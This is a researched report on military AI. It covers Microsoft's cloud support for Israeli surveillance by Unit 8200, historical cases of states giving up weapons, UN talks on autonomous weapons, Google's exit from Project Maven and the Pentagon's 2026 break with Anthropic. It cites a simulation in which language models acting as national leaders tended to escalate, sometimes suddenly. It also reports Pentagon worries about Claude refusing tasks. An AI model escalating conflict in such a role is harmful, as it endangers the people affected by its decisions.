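The war in Gaza strained the Israeli military's own servers. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's computing centre, told a conference near Tel Aviv that it was using cloud storage and AI from civilian technology companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression in Israel's war on Gaza* (2024) describes this as the first public confirmation. Dembinsky credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

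Mednick and colleagues used internal company data to measure part of the increase. In March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. The data it stored with Microsoft had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes). Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

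The 200-fold increase is the least informative of these figures, because Mednick and colleagues give no starting level and use of any new service can grow enormously from a small base. It measures use of the tools, not the number of targets or the military benefit. The smaller increases in storage and server use are better evidence of dependence, since they started from a level that was already large.

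An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance. The officer could quickly search the text for terms and patterns, such as people giving one another directions. The officer said the military could then cross-check the results with its in-house targeting systems to pinpoint locations.

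Microsoft's software could therefore affect who became a target, even though it did not choose targets itself. Another intelligence officer told AP about targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can invent sentences nobody spoke, though AP's data did not show which OpenAI models the military used. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations.

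Microsoft was one of several foreign suppliers. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Palantir has a "strategic partnership" to supply AI systems for the war effort, and the military has also used equipment from Cisco and Dell.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) reports that Google and Amazon agreed under Nimbus to set up data centres in Israel, so that foreign regulators could not reach the data. People in the industry also believe that the Nimbus contracts let the government collect data more freely than Microsoft's do, and make it hard for Google or Amazon to cancel. Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender but continued to sell to the Defence Ministry on standard commercial terms, and it held some of the military's data in Europe.

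### Microsoft's withdrawal from Unit 8200

Microsoft's relationship with Unit 8200, which the company later cut back, dates from 2021, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel, at Microsoft's headquarters. Sariel was enthusiastic about military AI and had written a book about it under a pen name. Ynetnews, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Nadella promised the unit a separate area within Azure and that Microsoft's engineers were told not to mention the unit by name.

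Unit 8200 used space on Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Its members summed up the project's aim as "a million calls an hour", according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Reason's *Israel used Microsoft to build a massive domestic eavesdropping system* (2025) cites leaked files in which the unit aimed to put 70% of its data on Azure. By July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes on a Microsoft server in the Netherlands, equivalent to 200 million hours of audio, although it is unclear how much of the data was calls.

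Microsoft at first defended its work. In May 2025, as Fortune reported, it acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call revealed the archive of calls. The Israeli military responded that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with" it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's May statement. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said that its standard terms prohibit using Azure to store the results of mass surveillance of civilians.

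On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including records of the Israeli Defence Ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled certain ministry subscriptions, along with the storage and AI services that came with them. Smith did not name the military unit affected, but news reports identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

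Microsoft relied on its own financial records, documents and messages, and had not looked at the recordings, because it promises customers not to access their content in such investigations. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had leaked information that Microsoft could not obtain and without which it might never have acted.

Most of the archive had probably gone by then. The Dutch data centre had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls, according to a *Guardian* passage reproduced by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2025). Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the country within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services, but the data's destination remains unconfirmed. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to requests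 for comment, and the digital-rights group EFF complained that Amazon had not acknowledged the group's request for transparency.

### What the military lost

An anonymous Israeli security official told AP that the cut-off would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek. The official had reason to play down the loss, but the statement is plausible for the stored calls because the unit had time to move them.

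Replacing the analysis tools was probably harder. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale data processing and AI-powered analysis, and that moving to another provider would take time. Azure had offered real-time processing and pattern recognition as well as storage. No public evidence shows how long the unit went without these tools, or whether it carried out fewer searches, arrests or strikes as a result.

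The cut-off may also have been easy to avoid. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop Unit 8200 from moving its work to one of them. Microsoft's management seems to have had similar concerns. Globes reports that in the spring of 2026 the company sent a team to Israel to examine its local branch's dealings with the Defence Ministry, including other units' use of Microsoft technology. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May, as did several managers. Globes and Ynetnews attribute Haimovich's departure to the inquiry, but ArcaMax notes that neither he nor Microsoft gave that reason.

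Microsoft closed the case in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts, a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, and a review of how it manages staff who hold security clearances in certain countries. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the report for leaving out the departures in Israel and notes that nobody had examined what the military's data contained.

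According to the same document, Microsoft still sells software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including translation, to Israel's Defence Ministry. So it has withdrawn from one unit's use of its technology but still supplies the Israeli military. On 7 December 2026 rights groups asked the Dutch data-protection authority to investigate another use. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, they cited leaked records as evidence that Microsoft's Dutch servers support an app through which Palestinians must apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records.

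Israel's defence ministry now relies less on Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that by May 2026 defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft to supply mainly simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both parties reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

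Microsoft's decision probably hastened a shift that would have happened anyway, at least in part. The government had chosen Amazon and Google in 2021 and was encouraging public bodies to move to them. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) describes civilian ministries making the same change, and the Finance Ministry replacing Microsoft's Office programs with Google's. The Defence Ministry had been slow to follow.

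The terms of use may have changed more than the technology. Microsoft's contract banned mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had just enforced that limit. If the recordings went to Amazon, and if the Nimbus terms are as permissive as people in the industry believe, Unit 8200 would have quickly found a substitute that worked about as well, from a supplier that imposed fewer limits and had less freedom to leave. However, Microsoft's ban had not stopped the unit from building its archive, so the withdrawal removed a restriction that had had little practical effect.

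Israel could replace Microsoft quickly because two competitors already had contracts to serve the government. If all three cloud companies had withdrawn together, the military would have lost much of its rented AI and had to rely on its own servers, which had trouble handling the load when the war began. Lavender could have kept scoring people, but perhaps with less data or slower updates. The reported terms of Nimbus would make such a joint withdrawal difficult.

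Israel is also buying AI that a foreign cloud company would find harder to switch off. In August 2026 the Defence Ministry placed a 14.9 million shekel order (a few million dollars) with Jeen Defense, an Israeli company whose software runs without an internet connection. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*, which draws on a company press release, the agreement could be worth 45 million shekels over two years. Jeen's chief executive hopes to build an Israeli equivalent of Palantir. The agreement is tiny compared with Nimbus, and Jeen did not make clear in the announcement whether the AI models inside its platform are Israeli or foreign.

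## Have states ever held back from a weapon they could build?

Governments have sometimes given up weapons they could build. Some kept their word, but the Soviet Union signed a ban on germ weapons and then secretly broke it. These cases are a better test of the claim that nobody can stop a military technology, alone or together, than the cases of China, Russia and Israel, which all found ways to build or buy military AI after a foreign company refused to supply it. Those three cases only show what one supplier can prevent.

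### Physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the atomic bomb from Germany by asking other scientists not to publish. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms the previous December. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that if each splitting atom released enough neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and suggested that they might agree to withhold their results.

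Joliot's team published in March anyway. Szilard and his allies then offered to hold back American papers if the French held back theirs. Joliot's team replied in April that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported similar work. On 22 April the team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons for each split atom, easily enough for a chain reaction. The Americans saw no point in keeping quiet alone and published too. Before the end of the month, physicists in Germany had alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear explosives, and officials had called a meeting of experts.

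Several teams were within weeks of the same result, so one team's silence could have delayed it only by weeks. A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 did better because more people joined. American physicists set up a committee that persuaded colleagues to hold back papers on uranium. Szilard also persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite and got a discouraging result, probably because his sample was impure. The German project then relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies later sabotaged and bombed.

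Fermi's silence may have delayed Germany by years, or by very little. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities in the graphite were to blame, and the German army seems to have thought purer graphite too expensive. Secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

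### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

The United States began its own project largely from fear that Germany would get the bomb first. But German leaders decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and their scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Allied intelligence officers learned that Germany was far behind from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The American project continued anyway, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following August.

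Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the Manhattan Project, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for Moscow, and he agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

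The first test explosion took place about seven months later, and there is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed it. The project employed more than 100,000 people, so others could take over one physicist's work. Replacing him would not have cancelled the effect of his example on colleagues who might have shared his doubts, but his promise of silence did. Rotblat had more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

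### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed, so his forecast was not simply wrong.

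Many more states could have built the bomb than did. Sweden worked towards one for years and dropped the idea in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up secret programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

Several things restrained them. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, which gave them less need for a bomb, and threatened to withdraw its support if they built one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed nearly all other states to do without nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Suppliers also restricted exports of the special equipment and materials needed to make them. The system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but cheated and later left.

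None of the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb by 1964 has given it up. The nuclear record is good evidence that governments can keep most other states from getting a powerful weapon, but not that great powers will renounce one they value. Great powers have accepted limits on numbers, though, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

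Those limits worked partly because inspectors could check compliance by measurement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart with a radiation detector, because the missiles' different warhead arrangements gave off different patterns of neutrons. The United States still left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and New START, which capped American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

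### Germ weapons and blinding lasers

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, although it had a large programme and had tested ways of spreading disease over wide areas. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and its germ research risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It destroyed its stocks without waiting for Moscow to do the same.

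The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but set up no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at nominally civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

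The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons, as far as anyone knows, but the Soviet Union did not follow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. A factory that brews anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines, so neither country could easily reassure the other. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats.

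Governments found it easier to ban blinding lasers. By 1995 the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser weapon, and the Chinese arms maker Norinco was offering one for sale. That October, states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms they consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently.

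Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damaged eyes by accident, and they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Few units had the new weapons, so no service had built its plans around them. The Red Cross and others had also made the prospect of thousands of blinded veterans hard to defend. The ban probably held because few commanders wanted to break it. The protocol has no inspectors, but nobody has documented large-scale use of blinding lasers since.

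### Conditions that favour restraint

States give up a weapon most easily when it has little military value. Decision-support systems would be hard to give up, because the American and Israeli militaries already use them to strike more targets in less time. Autonomous weapons are valuable where jamming cuts the link to a pilot, but much less so where a person could stay in control. Frontier models are useful for cyber operations, but a general has little to gain from letting one decide on nuclear war, because it might escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a simulation in which five commercial language models acted as national leaders. All five showed a tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Those models were old by 2026, but a later study of twelve newer ones found that better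 reasoning did not remove the danger.

Visible production lets each side check that the other is keeping its promise. A decision-support system is software on a server, which satellites cannot distinguish from other software. Observers can see a drone but not whether it is autonomous. Ukrainian specialists had to take apart Russia's V2U drones to find that some had no modem, and a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous overnight.

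Frontier models are easier to detect during training, which requires a vast number of specialised chips, along with buildings and power lines that inspectors could find. Once training ends, anyone with the parameters can copy them onto a disk. Inspectors could therefore count chips more easily than they could learn what an army does with a finished model. They have no equivalent of the neutron detectors used in nuclear inspections. Researchers are trying to work out what a model will do by studying its internal calculations, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

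Restraint is also easier when there are few suppliers, because fewer people have to agree. Thousands of organisations competed for the Chinese military's AI contracts, so a boycott could not stop most decision-support systems. Drone makers can buy cheap parts and download vision software for free. Frontier models are closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because only a few labs train the best ones and even fewer companies make the most advanced chips. But open-weight models have trailed the leading models by months, so an agreement among the top American labs would cause little delay unless the leading Chinese developers joined it.

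Stigma is strongest for autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Most people find it easier to object to a machine that kills on its own than to software that gives an officer a list of names, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each one. A general-purpose model attracts even less stigma, because it also writes emails and helps doctors. People object to particular uses of it, such as mass surveillance.

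The earlier weapons suggest that military value and ease of hiding matter more than stigma. Disgust at germ weapons was widespread, but it did not stop a government that could hide its laboratories. Nuclear weapons were extremely valuable, but states could limit them because missiles and enrichment plants are hard to hide. States agreed to ban blinding lasers, which were easy to hide but had little military value. Autonomous weapons have high military value and are easy to hide, so stigma alone is unlikely to restrain a government that is losing a war.

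### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, the treaty that produced the laser ban. A group of government experts has been drafting a "rolling text" of possible rules. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. Also in September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

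Supporters of a ban hoped that the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would start formal negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked states to use it to launch talks on a new protocol. In a joint appeal in August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president described the conference as the clearest path to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

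The conference works by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes in detail how the proposal shrank, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room could explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was still a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions.

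Løvold favours a treaty and publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for one, so his verdict of "watered down" is to be expected. The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

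The two main opponents gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to Jurist, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The majority replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. ABC News notes that both governments also want more freedom to develop the weapons. That motive fits their conduct better than the legal argument does, because a state that thought existing law sufficient would lose little by writing it down more clearly.

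### Votes, summits and talks with China

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes are a better guide to how many governments want rules. The 2023 figures below come from the United Nations, and the 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2025 figures come from Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does.

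| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| November 2025, First Committee | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025, First Committee | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| December 2025, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

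These resolutions bind nobody, and most of the states that voted for them have no frontier lab and few autonomous weapons to give up, so the positions of the states building these systems matter more. In 2023 Russia and India voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, while China and Israel abstained. The United States backed a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare reports that American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". It only encouraged states to study the risks and meet for three days.

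Support for voluntary declarations has also weakened. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 countries endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. None of these documents provided for inspections or penalties, so the refusals suggest that the two governments were unwilling to promise much even without enforcement.

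In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to have or offered a way to check that it was keeping its word. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead, and think automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground.

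American and Chinese officials have kept talking about AI since then. They discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, but an agreement on that could protect American labs' technology without limiting either country's military use of AI.

### Could anyone check a limit on military AI?

Recent diplomacy supports the sceptics. The United States has turned against measures it used to support, Russia can block the CCW, and nuclear treaties that took decades to build have lapsed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds three difficulties, which it takes from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure. It also changes so fast that a treaty may be out of date before diplomats finish it.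 The paper concedes that the time for AI arms control may not have come.

The second difficulty is less serious for the most capable models, because training them takes an enormous amount of hardware. Governments could register large stocks of advanced chips, inspect data centres and compare electricity use with what the owners declare. Such checks would be closer to nuclear inspections than to anything available for drones. But they would cover civilian as well as military work, so companies would have to open their most valuable sites to foreign inspectors. They would also miss small models such as the one in the V2U.

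For autonomous weapons, states might do better to limit use than possession. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, does not forbid owning them. Investigators can examine wreckage after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and a treaty could require armies to record who approved each strike. Some violations would come to light too late to help the victims, but commanders would still have a reason to keep a person in charge if they expected to face a court or lose allies.

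Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold urges. Governments did this when the CCW's consensus rule blocked a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the trade in mines shrank and many countries destroyed their stocks. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could also restrain some armies and arms exporters, but its members might leave if they feared an invasion.

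Smaller steps need less trust. During the Cold War, governments used confidence-building measures, such as notifying each other of exercises, to reduce the risk of accidental war without cutting any weapons. Militaries could similarly share how they test AI or agree on signals that mark an uncrewed ship as autonomous. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI might help states monitor agreements and make binding commitments. Both sides would have to trust the monitoring system, which is hard when neither can yet prove what a model will do.

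The United States and China could most easily build on their promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because neither gains much from handing that decision to a machine. Each could tell the other where humans must approve an order, and their officers could practise reporting false alarms. Because such an agreement would cover only nuclear launches, neither government would have to reveal the software it uses to find targets, but the agreement also wouldn't limit the targeting systems and drones that armies already use in war.

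## What happened when companies left American military work?

A treaty on military AI needs several governments to agree, but a company can stop supplying an army on its own, and an army can drop a company. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested. In 2026 the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on the use of its model, Claude. Both events were natural experiments, or tests that nobody arranged. Each removed one supplier while the military's demand for AI continued, so they give some evidence on whether another supplier steps in, how soon, and how good its product is.

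### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained neural networks on hand-labelled images, and the networks marked vehicles, buildings and other objects in new video for an analyst to check. The first algorithms reached American forces in the Middle East at the end of 2017.

Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company. It supplied machine-learning software, engineers and cloud computing. Executives told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails put it at $15 million and mentioned hopes of up to $250 million a year. The company described the work as "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for humans to review. Employees who objected replied that an officer could use those images to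 decide whom to strike.

The contract became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". He said Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In October Google dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

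### Who took over Maven

There is no public sign that Project Maven ever paused. The Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers before Google's contract ended. ECS Federal remained the main contractor, and Clarifai, a New York start-up, was already building image-recognition software for the project. Anduril, a young weapons company, had joined by early 2019, and Palantir had taken on much of the work by the end of that year. Contract records that surfaced in 2021 show that Amazon and Microsoft had won Maven subcontracts worth about $50 million, several times what Google had told its staff it was earning.

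Google did not withdraw completely. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior executive, told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

Competitors did not follow Google's example. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon said that America would be in trouble if its technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised to keep selling to the military. The protest may have had more influence on the Pentagon. Within weeks of Greene's announcement, a board of outside advisers began drafting ethical principles for military AI, which the department adopted in February 2020. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. The principles did not ban any particular weapon.

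Maven now does much more than sort video. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts detections from drones, satellites and other sources on one map, where a user can select a target, compare the weapons in range and send a proposed strike for approval. The Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. CSET reported in 2024 that, with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

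Maven's recognition software, however, was less accurate than soldiers in the same corps. According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024, the soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Google employed some of the world's best computer-vision researchers and might have done better, but part of the difficulty is a shortage of suitable pictures, which any supplier would have faced. Nobody has compared the replacement with what Google would have built, so Google's exit may have delayed the project or made the software somewhat worse.

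If Google had stayed on Maven, it could hardly have kept its 2018 principles while supplying a system that later supported strikes on 2,000 targets in four days. It would have had to leave later or abandon the principles sooner.

### Google's return

Google returned to Pentagon work in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon awards (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). When GenAI.mil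 opened in December, Google's Gemini was the only model on it.

Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The staff who won it in 2018 had no contract or law to enforce it, and managers could withdraw it once military work looked more attractive. When the Pentagon needed substitutes for Claude in 2026, it turned to Google, among other companies.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's position before the dispute was much stronger than Google's had been in 2018. Claude became the first frontier model on the American government's classified networks through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon, and in early 2026 it was still the only one the military had on those networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later called this reliance on one model a mistake.

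Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record of what happened next. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Amodei, its chief executive, gave a different reason for each. He thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but he did not reject such weapons in principle and offered to help research ways to make them reliable.

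His objection to mass surveillance was that the law had fallen behind the technology. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the government can already collect a great deal of information about Americans, from social media posts to permits for carrying concealed guns. A person would need a long time to combine such records into a picture of one citizen's life, but a model could do it for millions of people, perhaps without breaking any existing law. A contract that allowed every lawful use might therefore allow this kind of surveillance.

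Both prohibitions were narrow and did not cover surveillance of foreigners, intelligence analysis or planning for air strikes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, emails between Amodei and Michael that a court released in July confirm that they were arguing over these limits, not over whether the military could use Claude at all.

### The Pentagon's case against limits

Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI for either purpose, but objected to letting a supplier write the rules. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that both prohibitions had a considerable "gray area" around them, and that the military could not negotiate individual cases with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task.

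Cases in that grey area are easy to imagine. If an officer approves an attack on every military vehicle in a valley and a group of drones then decides which vehicles to hit, people could disagree about whether the drones are fully autonomous weapons. They could also disagree about how many Americans' records an analyst may search when looking for a suspected spy before the search becomes mass surveillance. "All lawful uses" terms have grey areas too, since lawyers often disagree about what the law permits. Under those terms the Pentagon's own lawyers settle the doubtful cases, while under Anthropic's terms the company would have had some say.

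A second worry was that the software might stop during an operation. Anthropic told a court in March that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the military's own classified systems. If that is right, Anthropic could not have halted a mission, but Claude might still have refused an instruction. The military could find some of those refusals by testing the model beforehand, though probably not all.

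Personal and political motives may also have contributed. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and embraced the chance to pick a public fight.

### The supply-chain risk designation

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Anthropic refused on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company working with the military could do any business with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the military during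 a transition of up to six months, according to the order quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth then signed a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Fortune (2026) called the designation unprecedented. The government normally reserves it for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

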